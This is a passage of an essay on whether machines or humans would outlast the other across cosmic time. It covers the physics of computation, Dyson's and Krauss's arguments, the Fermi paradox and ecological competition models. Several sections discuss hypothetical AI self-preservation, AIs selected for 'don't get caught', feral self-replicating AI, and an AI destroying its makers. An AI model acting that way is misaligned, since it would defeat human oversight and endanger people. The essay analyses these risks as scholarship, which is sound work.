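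A small living crew could avoid it. At Hein's figure, 98 people would need a ship of about 10,000 tonnes, and their descendants could raise children from the frozen embryos on arrival. The ship would be much heavier than one carrying only embryos, but it would have only a tenth of the mass of a ship for 1,000 people.

Without such a crew, machines would control the air, the food and everything the children learned about Earth. They would also decide whether to thaw the embryos. If they chose not to, people on Earth would not find out for at least four years, and could respond only by sending a message.

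## Energy and survival in the very distant future

Settling other stars would let people or machines outlive the Sun, but both would need energy to keep thinking. Machines may have their largest advantage here, because they could think at low temperatures, where each thought can take far less energy. Physicists have argued since 1979 about whether this could let a mind think forever.

### The least energy a thought can take

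In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit. The Landauer limit is:

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

Here *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature (300 kelvin) the limit is 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space today, it is 2.9 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules, a hundred times less.

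Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. This removes one bit of disorder from the memory, so at least as much disorder has to appear somewhere else, usually as heat. A computer can in principle avoid adding this disorder by never erasing anything. It keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to its starting state. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that it would still have to erase bits to correct errors and make room for new memories.

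Living cells come surprisingly close to the limit. In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) calculated the least energy needed to put amino acids in the right order in a protein. Each step selects one of 20 kinds of amino acid, a choice that carries about 4.3 bits of information. A ribosome uses only about 26 times the minimum energy.

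| Step | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an amino acid to a protein | 3.2 × 10<sup>-19</sup> | 26 |
| Copying a letter of DNA | 9.5 × 10<sup>-19</sup> | 165 |
| One signal across a synapse in the brain | 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>-13</sup> | 7 million to 70 million |
| One 16-bit calculation on an AI chip | 4.5 × 10<sup>-13</sup> | 160 million |

The last two rows are rough estimates. The brain's figure divides its 20 watts by perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synaptic signals a second. The chip's figure divides the 1,000 watts used by Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, by about 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. Each calculation switches roughly a thousand logic gates, so the chip uses about 160,000 times the limit per gate. Even by that fairer measure, a ribosome is about 6,000 times closer to its minimum than the chip is.

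The brain's advantage in energy efficiency over the chip is smaller and less certain. A synaptic signal uses between a twentieth and a half of the energy of one calculation on the chip, but nobody knows how many calculations a signal is equivalent to. If the brain does 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second, as Hein assumed for his probe, it is two million times as efficient as the chip. Part of the gap comes from the energy chips use to make exact copying possible, as Hinton conceded.

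Chips keep improving, so biology may not lead for long. But no ordinary chip could run right at the limit, because heat would flip its switches too often. The chance of a flip is about *e*<sup>-*E*/*kT*</sup>, where *E* is the energy barrier that holds the switch in place, so a barrier of *kT* ln 2 gives a chance of one in two.

Running a computer colder lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit but makes it harder to get rid of heat. A machine at 3 kelvin could use a hundredth as much energy per bit as one at 300 kelvin, but cold surfaces radiate very weakly, and the sky, at 2.7 kelvin, radiates about two-thirds as much back. To do the same work at the same speed, the colder machine would need a radiator about three million times as large. With a smaller radiator, it would have to run more slowly.

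### Deadlines for Earth and the stars

*The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not* (Overbye, 2002) collects astronomers' forecasts for the distant future. Earth becomes uninhabitable in about two billion years, when the slowly warming Sun sets off a runaway greenhouse effect. Animals may have only half as long. In 2021 Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard estimated that the atmosphere will lose most of its oxygen in about a billion years.

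| Years from now | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | Earth loses most of its oxygen |
| 2 billion | Earth becomes too hot for life |
| 5 billion | The Sun swells up and dies |
| 150 billion | Expansion carries almost all other galaxies out of sight |
| 1.4 trillion | Space reaches its lowest temperature, if dark energy is constant |
| 100 trillion | Stars stop forming |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | Galaxies collapse into black holes |
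| 10<sup>64</sup> to 10<sup>98</sup> | Black holes evaporate |

Machines could escape the first three deadlines more easily than people because they need no air or farms. Lovelock thought, however, that machines that stayed on Earth would also need a cool planet. But people would have plenty of time to leave too, or even to move the Earth. In 2001, Donald Korycansky and two colleagues calculated that steering a large asteroid past the Earth about every 6,000 years could gradually push the planet away from the Sun.

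Energy would still be available after stars stopped forming, though survival would be harder for both humans and machines. Small stars burn for trillions of years, and a civilisation could fuse leftover hydrogen in reactors. People would have to stay near 300 kelvin throughout, which Dyson estimated would take about 200 watts each, while a machine could save energy by slowing down or switching off.

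The cooling of space is the only change in the table that would help a machine, though a warm body would gain almost nothing from it.

### Dyson's plan for endless thought

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) tried to work out whether life could last forever. He first asked whether consciousness depends on what a brain is made of or only on how it is organised. If consciousness needs flesh, life needs warmth and will end when the energy to provide it runs out. Dyson called himself a philosophical optimist and assumed that organisation is enough.

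He also assumed that a creature rebuilt to run at half the temperature would think the same thoughts half as fast. Each thought would take half the energy, as in Landauer's formula, so the creature would need only a quarter of the power.

A creature could therefore have infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of energy. Suppose its temperature falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time. Over successive periods of equal length, it has 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on units of thought, which add up to infinity, though very slowly. It uses 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on units of energy, which never add up to more than about 1.65.

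This simple version fails because, below a certain temperature, the creature could not get rid of its waste heat fast enough. The heat it produces falls with the square of its temperature, but Dyson showed that the most heat a given amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature would think for a while, then switch off while its radiator shed the built-up heat, and it would sleep for a larger share of the time as the universe cooled. In his worked example, both the creature's temperature and the share of time it spends awake fall as *t*<sup>-3/8</sup>. The total number of thoughts then grows as the fourth root of time, so ten times as many thoughts take 10,000 times as long. He estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could go on forever with about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

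### Krauss and Starkman's objection

Twenty years later, the physicists Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that this could not work in any expanding universe. They began with the alarm clock that would have to wake the sleepers. It would use energy, and any clock made from a finite amount of matter would eventually fail, with nobody awake to repair it.

Their deeper objection comes from quantum mechanics. A system of fixed size can have only certain energies, with a gap between the lowest and the next. To cross the gap, the system has to absorb energy from its surroundings, and the chance of absorbing enough depends on the gap divided by *kT*. The chance is about 1 in 22,000 if the gap is ten times *kT*, and about 1 in 10<sup>43</sup> if it is a hundred times *kT*.

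Each time a finite system erases a bit, it gives off heat and drops to a lower energy level, and it has only a finite number of levels. As the universe cools, the thermal energy *kT* keeps shrinking, but the gap between levels does not. The system ends up stuck at the lowest level, where it can hold a fixed record but can no longer process anything.

Reversible computing would not solve this, because a finite memory eventually fills up. A mind that never erased anything could then only rearrange the same data, which Krauss and Starkman did not count as life.

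### Dyson's expanding dust cloud

Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that both sides were right, but about different kinds of life. He agreed that digital life must end, because it stores information in separate states with fixed gaps between them, but he thought analog life might last forever.

His example was the Black Cloud from a 1957 novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, a living cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. Every grain eventually freezes into its lowest energy state, so nothing can happen inside the grain. But the cloud stores its information in the positions and motions of its grains, and it can grow.

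If the cloud becomes 100 times as wide, each grain has a million times as much room. The energy of the forces between the grains falls as they move apart, so their temperature falls by a factor of 100 and their typical speed by a factor of 10. Across all three directions, the range of possible velocities shrinks by a factor of 1,000. The number of states open to a grain depends on both its room and its range of velocities, so it rises by a factor of a million divided by a thousand, or 1,000. The gaps between energy levels shrink faster than the temperature does, so the cloud never gets stuck.

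This answers the energy-gap argument, which assumes a system of fixed size. It shows that the cloud would have enough states to think with, but not that it could think. Krauss told Overbye that nobody knows whether such a life form can exist.

The cloud would be very hard to back up, like the analog computers that Hinton calls mortal. Small errors would also build up, because an analog signal has no exact level to return to. A mind that lasted forever would have to survive both broken hardware, which digital minds do better, and the cold, which Dyson's analog minds do better. Human brains may be partly analog, but this would not help them, because they have a fixed size and stop working when they freeze.

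### The lowest temperature in an accelerating universe

Dyson's original plan assumed the expansion of the universe was slowing down. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that it is speeding up. Physicists call the cause dark energy. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, which means every cubic metre of space always contains the same small amount of dark energy.

A cosmological constant would limit the energy supply. Beyond a horizon about 18 billion light years away, space expands too fast for light ever to cross the gap. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagined self-copying machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they find into radiation, and beam it home. These machines could deliver at most about 3.5 × 10<sup>67</sup> joules.

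It would also set a lowest temperature. The horizon gives off faint radiation, as a black hole does, which would keep space at about 2.7 × 10<sup>-30</sup> kelvin forever. Cooling anything further would take more energy than it saved. Dividing the energy supply by the Landauer limit at that temperature gives about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, the most that anyone could ever erase.

This means the analog cloud could not think forever either. The energy needed for each thought could no longer keep shrinking, so a finite supply would allow only a finite number of thoughts. The cloud also could not keep growing, because beyond a certain size dark energy would pull the grains apart. Overbye reported that Dyson accepted this result for a universe whose expansion accelerates forever.

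The limit is still enormous. Dyson estimated that humanity processes about 10<sup>33</sup> bits in each one-second moment of consciousness. At that rate, 10<sup>120</sup> bits would last a society of the same complexity for more than 10<sup>79</sup> years of experienced time. Ten billion people in warm bodies would use the same energy in about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> years. In theory, the coldest possible machines could think for about 10<sup>32</sup> times as long as people could.

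In practice the advantage would be much smaller. At the lowest temperature, heat radiation has a wavelength longer than the distance to the horizon, so no radiator could emit it properly. Sandberg and colleagues expect quantum effects to replace heat as the main limit on error correction below about 10<sup>-8</sup> kelvin. If the savings stopped there, a machine could still have about 30 billion times as many thoughts per joule as a warm body.

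### What DESI could change

Dark energy may not be constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has mapped nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars (the very bright centres of distant galaxies). In March 2025 its team reported signs that dark energy is weakening. The evidence depends on combining the map with other measurements, and it fell short of the standard physicists require for a discovery.

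Evidence since then has been mixed. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reported in August that a newer result had moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. A month later, a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars added support for changing dark energy, according to Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026). Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects a separate 2025 claim that the expansion is no longer accelerating.

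If dark energy weakens, endless thought might be possible again. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. A cosmological constant has a *w* of exactly −1. If *w* stays fixed at any value above that, the horizon keeps growing and its temperature falls as 1/*t*. Dyson's plan only requires the temperature to fall slightly faster than *t*<sup>-1/3</sup>, so his hibernating beings could keep thinking forever on a finite supply of energy, even while the universe's expansion accelerated.

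But their memory would be finite, because acceleration would still put most matter out of reach. They could keep thinking forever only by forgetting old thoughts. Freese and Kinney also argue that a growing horizon would keep opening up lower energy states, which would answer Krauss and Starkman's objection, but they call this speculative.

If the acceleration stopped, the argument over digital and analog life would reopen. Dark energy could also change so much that the universe collapsed in a "Big Crunch", though *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) calls this a remote possibility. A collapse would be worse for everyone. Dyson calculated that the rising heat would allow only a finite number of thoughts, however fast a mind ran. DESI's measurements of the past cannot settle which of these futures is right. Predicting trillions of years ahead would require a theory of what dark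 energy is.

### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold, a civilisation might save its energy for later. Sandberg and colleagues propose that it would gather its materials early and then lie dormant until space had cooled. After 1.4 trillion years, one joule would be enough to erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it is today. The researchers call this strategy aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, and suggest it as a reason nobody has seen aliens.

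*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) replies that the proposal gets the physics wrong. The proposal assumes that a computer has to dump its disorder into the background radiation of space, which takes more energy when the radiation is warmer. But a computer can put disorder into any matter that is not yet fully disordered, and the universe is full of such matter.

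A civilisation with one hot object and one cold one could run an engine between them to erase bits, pushing the resulting disorder into the cold object, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how much more disorder the two objects can take in. The temperature of the sky does not affect this number, so the civilisation would not gain by waiting for the sky to cool.

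A civilisation would gain from waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it all to one temperature. Even then, it could postpone the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation and using it as a new store for disorder. Bennett and colleagues add that their model leaves out several features of the real universe, so a civilisation might have no reason to wait even at that stage.

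Cold machines could still get more thoughts out of their last reserves than warm bodies could, but their objection reverses the advice about timing. Stars constantly use up the difference between hot and cold by pouring light into empty space, so a civilisation that wanted to think as much as possible would have good reason to take control of them early.

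## Whether machine intelligence would spread, and what the empty sky shows

Not every civilisation would want to control the stars. Machines could have every ability that expansion requires and still stay at home.

### Resources as a common subgoal

One reason to expect machine intelligence to spread is that more matter and energy would help with almost any goal. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, describes this idea, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A capable machine might pursue self-preservation, power and resources even if nobody designed it to, because they are useful for so many purposes. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," so even a machine built only to fetch coffee would have a reason to keep itself running.

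This is a better explanation of why a machine would protect itself than of why it would cross interstellar space. A machine that wants to prove as many theorems as possible can use every star it reaches, but one that looks after a single city gains almost nothing from a star 1,000 light years away, because fetching anything from there would take at least 2,000 years. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that extra resources become less valuable as a society grows richer and safer, which would further weaken the motive to expand.

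### Hendrycks on selection among machines

Expansion could also become common even if very few machines tried to expand at first. Suppose one probe in a million copies itself every 1,000 years, its copies do the same, and the others never copy themselves. After 20,000 years the copiers would make up about half of all probes, and after 30,000 years they would outnumber the rest by about a thousand to one.

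Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection is likely to shape AI on Earth too. He uses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI can easily meet all three, because companies adapt their systems to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and imitate the products that sell. AI generations might eventually take minutes, compared with decades for humans.

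Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AIs, meaning those that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He compares an AI that follows the rule "never break the law" with one that follows the rule "don't get caught". The second AI has more options, so it will tend to perform better, and companies under pressure from rivals will tend to copy it.

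### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think this makes it selfish. Farm animals also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet many are docile because people chose which ones to breed. Developers likewise choose which AIs to keep, and customers mostly want obedient ones. Engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival products, so AI development looks much less like evolution in the wild.

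The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels challenged this comparison in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They pointed out that a cow's milk yield doesn't affect whether a farmer can control it, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other species. They added that thousands of people can copy and modify openly available models, so no single breeder is in charge.

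In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that thousands of breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that their different aims make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. On intelligence, he says that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program only picks moves on a board, while an AI agent can act in the world.

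Both sides agree that AIs would be dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich describe such AIs as having "gone feral". Boudry gives a small-scale example, Tierra, a computer world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites that lived on other parasites. Müller and his colleagues add that any imperfect attempt to wipe out self-copying programs would favour the ones best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

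A self-replicating interstellar probe would have almost no supervision, because corrections from home would take years to arrive. The comparison with breeding is therefore fairly convincing for commercial AI on Earth but much less so for such probes.

Exact copying would be a better safeguard for probes. Selection needs variation, and a probe that checked its program against a digital fingerprint would almost never pass on an altered goal by accident. A line of cautious probes could stay cautious for a very long time if they did not rewrite their goals as they learned. But selection could still act among probes from different makers, and those built to spread would become the most common.

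### Reasons to stay at home

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argues that the drive to expand is a product of biological evolution. Living things fill every available habitat because natural selection favors those that leave the most descendants. Postbiological minds would have no genes to pass on and might not have this drive. He thinks many futurists are inconsistent because they explain human ambition by natural selection, then expect the same ambition in minds that natural selection no longer shapes.

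Ćirković contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps expanding, with a "city-state", which tries to make the best use of what it has. A city-state would avoid the long signal delays between stars. It would also have plenty of energy at home, since fusion releases less than 1% of a star's mass as energy, and he estimates that the gravity of the star's remnant could provide at least ten times as much. He adds that settling living planets would destroy their ecosystems, and that an empire's military could turn against its own citizens.

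These are good reasons for a civilisation to stay small, but they do not show that every civilisation would. If machines copied themselves with variations, selection would begin again and could bring back the drive to expand. Ćirković's city-states would also send out tiny probes to watch the galaxy, so his argument explains why we see no empires better than it explains why we see no probes.

Rees and Livio make a similar argument in Scientific American. They say machine evolution will not involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". They suggest electronic minds might lead quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years. That is possible, but they give no reason to think it would be typical.

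The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed another reason for restraint in a Russian article in May 2026. According to Ivliev, Popov expects civilisations to hand more of their biggest decisions to AI as those decisions become too complex for people. A rational AI might then reject galactic expansion if the main motives for it were prestige and romance.

### Ivliev's case for quiet backups

Ivliev agrees with Popov about prestige but argues that a rational AI would still want backups, because a civilisation around a single star could lose everything in one disaster. Once machines could run, repair and extend industry in space by themselves, sending backups to other stars would take few resources. *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes this as expansion to manage risk.

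The backups would be small probes carrying archives, genomes or perhaps embryos. They would hibernate for long periods, use little power and make only a limited number of copies. Sending one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years would take only one launch a year for 10,000 years. Ivliev says the programme is worthwhile if:

$$pV > c$$

Here *p* is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation without backups, *c* is the share of the civilisation's energy budget that the programme uses, and *V* is the value the civilisation places on its survival, in the same units as *c*. If survival is worth as much as the whole budget and *p* is one in a thousand, the civilisation should be willing to use up to a thousandth of its budget on backups.

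Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes may be far too light to carry a factory. But accelerating even a probe as heavy as NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed to 1% of light speed would take less than seven hours of the world's present energy use, not counting engine losses and braking.

The formula has a bigger problem, because it assumes that backups always work and never become dangerous. Let *q* be the chance that a backup saves the civilisation after a disaster, and *r* the added chance that the probes or their descendants destroy it. The condition then becomes roughly:

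$$(pq - r)V > c$$

If *r* is larger than *pq*, a rational civilisation would stay at home however cheap the probes were. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that self-copying probes could overrun the galaxy. Ivliev answers that a civilisation could limit the copying and keep the ability to shut its probes down. This would be easier with a few simple archives than with a population of intelligent machines spread over many light years.

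### Whether one exception is enough

Restraint can explain the silence only if almost every civilisation practises it. Suppose each civilisation independently has a 99% chance of holding back. The chance that all of them hold back is about 90% with ten civilisations, 37% with 100, and 0.004% with 1,000.

However, the choices might not be independent. If expansion were a mistake and every advanced mind discovered why, they might all hold back. But neither Popov's objection to prestige nor Ćirković's preference for efficiency would persuade a machine that valued expansion for its own sake.

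A civilisation that did try to expand would also have to succeed. Ćirković mentions a proposal that efficient neighbours might contain a would-be empire. But to contain empires throughout the galaxy, those neighbours would need machines almost everywhere, so they would have spread too.

Expansion would also eventually stop if each settlement founded fewer than one new settlement on average. ESA's *Investigating Fermi paradox* (2025) notes that in some simulations the galaxy settles into a stable pattern of populated clusters and empty regions. One exception is therefore enough only if its machines keep making working copies and nobody stops them. Machines that copied themselves accurately and had expansion as a fixed goal would have a good chance of meeting the first condition.

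### What the silence could mean

Machines have had plenty of time to reach Earth. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart calculated that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could send probes throughout the galaxy in 650,000 to two million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Ćirković cites an estimate that the typical rocky planet in the galaxy is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. In that time, a probe moving at only 1% of light speed could cross the galaxy 180 times.

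Suppose that, on average, *λ* independent groups of machines would have reached the solar system and left visible signs. The chance of seeing none is *e*<sup>-*λ*</sup>, which is about 5% when *λ* is three. So if a million civilisations arose early enough, probably no more than about three of them sent out machines that spread this far and remained noticeable. Civilisations might be rare, short-lived, unwilling to expand or hard to detect, and we cannot tell which from the lack of visible signs alone.

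The simplest explanation is that nobody else arose. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replaced single guesses for the terms in the Drake equation with ranges of plausible values, because the average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a large chance of zero. If there is a 10% chance that the galaxy has 10,000 civilisations and a 90% chance that it has none, the average is 1,000, but the galaxy is probably empty. Using values from earlier studies, they found about a 30% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way, as De Visscher (2020) reports in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*. The chance was higher with broader ranges. If nobody else arose, the silence is not evidence of how easily machines spread.

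Another possibility is that civilisations arise but soon die. The astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that advanced AI could limit their lifetimes, according to Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024). AI might develop so quickly that it destroys or destabilises a civilisation before that civilisation can settle safely on more than one planet. Garrett suggests a typical lifetime of under 200 years. If one civilisation appeared each year, the galaxy would then have fewer than 200 at a time, and the nearest would typically be thousands of light years away.

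Machines might also exist but be hard to see. Ćirković points out that wasted energy makes a civilisation visible from far away, so a very efficient one could be almost invisible. A survey of infrared data found no obvious case of a civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight. Ivliev takes this as evidence against enormous civilisations that use vast amounts of energy, but small probes could easily have escaped notice. Centauri Dreams (2026) notes that much of the solar system remains unsearched. AI models have already identified human-made debris in pictures of the Moon, and they could also look for alien objects there.

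Very fast expansion could also be hard to see because, as Aaronson explains in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, there may be only a short time between seeing such a civilisation and being overrun by it. If one set out from 100 million light years away at 99% of light speed, its machines would arrive only about a million years after the light from their departure. At half the speed of light, the gap would be 100 million years. This could help explain why nobody sees expansion in distant galaxies, but not the silence in our own, where an early expansion would have finished long ago.

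Ivliev thinks the best explanation for the empty sky is that no old civilisation within reach ever developed industry that could run itself in space. Unlike restraint or hiding, this explanation does not require many independent civilisations to behave in the same way. Preferring it is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the main obstacle is the origin of life, the evolution of intelligence or the survival of a technological society.

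### De Visscher's simulation

De Visscher, a chemical engineer at Concordia University in Canada, tested an idea much like Dick's postbiological universe by running the Drake equation at least 100,000 times for each set of assumptions. Each run used random values for star formation, planets, life, intelligence and technology to estimate how many biological and artificial intelligences in the galaxy could communicate between stars.

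For most inputs, De Visscher made every tenfold step within a range equally likely. He assumed, for example, that between 1 and 100 stars form each year and that between 0.1% and 100% of living worlds develop intelligence. The share of intelligent species that learn to communicate between stars ranges from 1% to 100%. The share that build an AI able to do so ranges from 0.01% to 100%, because he treats this as an extra hurdle. Lifetimes range from 100 years to 10 billion years.

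He tried three combinations of lifetimes. The last three columns of the table give the share of runs in which biological intelligence, artificial intelligence or neither dominated the Milky Way.

| Median biological lifetime | Median AI lifetime | Biological | Artificial | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 million years | 15.7% | 48.2% | 36.1% |
| 1 million years | 1 million years | 29.1% | 48.0% | 22.9% |
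| 1,000 years | 100 million years | 3.4% | 75.0% | 21.6% |

Raising the median AI lifetime from one million to 100 million years increases AI's share from 48% to 75%. But AI comes out ahead even when AI and biological civilisations have the same lifetimes and the biological ones are about 100 times as numerous. This is because De Visscher counts the galaxy as dominated by AI whenever it contains more than one AI civilisation, however many biological ones there are. He justifies this by assuming that AI would spread much faster.

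The opposite rule, counting biology as dominant wherever it is present, would reverse that result. With equal lifetimes, the median number of biological civilisations is 68, so more than half of the runs contain at least one and would count as dominated by biology. At most 27% would count as dominated by AI. The simulation therefore cannot show that AI would dominate unless one already accepts that AI spreads faster.

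For the whole visible universe, AI dominates in at least 99.5% of runs in all three scenarios. But the rule for counting AI as dominant is even looser here, since one AI civilisation among ten billion galaxies is enough. The result also depends on how easily life begins. When De Visscher made the origin of life extremely unlikely, about 95% of runs gave an empty galaxy and 70% an empty universe, although AI still came out ahead of biology in the rest.

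The percentages are also not adjusted for the silence. If any AI in the galaxy would have been obvious to us, we should discard the runs that contain one. In the scenario with the shortest lifetimes for both, about 70% of the remaining runs have an empty galaxy and 30% have only biological civilisations. De Visscher avoids this conclusion by suggesting that AIs would have no interest in us and would not waste energy on signals we could detect. He also expects AIs that meet to merge, which would leave no rogue to break the silence. The simulation does not test these assumptions about how AIs would behave.

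### AI that destroys its makers

Even if AI usually destroys the civilisation that builds it, that would not by itself explain why the sky looks empty, because the AI would remain and could settle the galaxy itself, perhaps with less moral restraint than its makers.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, argues that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would probably have at least some interest in expanding afterwards. Even if it killed them only to protect itself, its concern for its own safety would give it good reason to put backups around other stars. The post concludes that either AI usually destroys itself along with its makers, or humans are the first in the galaxy to reach this stage.

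An AI could fail to outlast its makers. If it killed them before it could manufacture its own chips, its hardware would probably fail within decades. A civilisation might also destroy itself by using AI to design a plague or fight a war, even if the AI had no goals of its own. But disasters like these would explain the silence only if they stopped almost every civilisation. If a million civilisations had built advanced AI and only one in a thousand had left a machine able to keep going, there would still be 1,000 machines that could have spread across the galaxy.

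## Whether there is room for both humans and machines

Machines could spread across the galaxy without wiping out people first. Some writers hope that machines suited to space would have little use for Earth and leave it to the creatures that need air, water and soil.

### Schmidhuber's emigrating machines

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose 1990s work on neural networks later powered speech recognition on smartphones, has argued for decades that there is room for both. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that machines smarter than people would at first study their makers closely, but later care much more about each other. He expected them to leave Earth because space has about a billion times as much sunlight: "They will emigrate and be far away from humans."

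He thinks creatures are mostly interested in their own kind, because those are the ones they can work with or have to compete with. People are much smarter than frogs, he said, but there are still lots of frogs. Speaking to Philipp Gerbert, in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he used ants as his example and said that they weigh about as much in total as people do. (In 2022 Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues put the figure nearer a fifth.)

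Ants do well alongside people mainly because they need few of the things people want. Machines might have no interest in people and still want the land people live on.

The argument also depends on timing. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the near future to centre on humans and machines to move into space later. But machines would need mines, power stations and chip plants on Earth before they could leave it. He accepted in an interview with Tian (2024), *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, that people still have to run and repair these facilities. In May 2026 he told an audience in Croatia that AI had not yet conquered the physical world, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026).

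Nobody knows when machines could survive without humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while Timothy Lee thinks it might never happen. Whenever it comes, the years just before machines leave Earth could bring the fastest industrial growth the planet has ever had. Some machines might also stay, just as some plants and animals stayed in the sea when others moved onto land.

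### What ecology predicts

In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature, in a flask with a shared food supply, and one of them died out. The chemist Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, applies this result to people and AI. He thinks they are competing for land now but that AI will find better energy sources in space. A boundary would then separate the two, like the treeline between forest and grass.

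Ecologists study this kind of competition with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion* gives in this form:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = r_1x_1\left(1-\frac{x_1+a_{12}x_2}{K_1}\right), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = r_2x_2\left(1-\frac{a_{21}x_1+x_2}{K_2}\right)$$

Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be the number of people and *x*<sub>2</sub> the number of machines. Each *r* is how fast a population grows when it has plenty of room, and each *K* is the largest population that could be sustained if the other did not exist. The overlap *a*<sub>12</sub> is how much of people's room one machine takes up, compared with one person, and *a*<sub>21</sub> is how much of the machines' room one person takes up, compared with one machine.

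To find out whether both can last, ecologists imagine that one population has filled all its room and ask whether a few members of the other could still increase. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022) describes this test, which both populations have to pass:

$$K_1 > a_{12}K_2 \quad \text{and} \quad K_2 > a_{21}K_1$$

For two populations to coexist, each has to limit its own growth more than it limits the other's. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* gives the example of species that are each better at using a different resource.

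Suppose humans and machines use mostly separate resources, with room for 10 billion people on Earth and a trillion machines in space. Suppose also that each machine takes up a thousandth of the room a person needs, and each person takes up a hundredth of the room a machine needs. A trillion machines would then take up the room of one billion people, so the equations settle at about 9 billion people and almost a trillion machines.

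Even this small overlap could leave no room for people, because it is multiplied by the number of machines. If there were 10 trillion machines and each took up a thousandth of a person's room, no people would be left. For people to survive, the machines would have to grow almost entirely off Earth.

Now suppose both depend on the same land and electricity. Earth could support 10 billion people or 60 billion machines, and each person takes up as much room as five machines. Sixty billion machines would need the room of 12 billion people, which is more than there is. Ten billion people would need the room of only 50 billion machines, so machines could still increase. An advantage of just 20% is therefore enough for machines to replace people completely, though it could take a long time. If people's numbers grow by 2% a year when they have plenty of room, they would eventually fall by 0.4% a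 year, halving about every 170 years.

The mathematician Vito Volterra proved a similar result in 1928. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) explains that when two species compete for a single resource, one must die out unless they are exactly evenly matched. Small populations are less predictable. In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulations that differed only in their random events ranged from extinction within one season to coexistence for over a million generations.

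The equations leave out intentions, planning and law, which is the biggest problem with applying them to people and machines. *Paramecium* cannot see that it is about to lose, but people could refuse to build more machines, or pass laws that reserve land for farms. Machines could also plan to leave room for people, or attack them long before food ran short.

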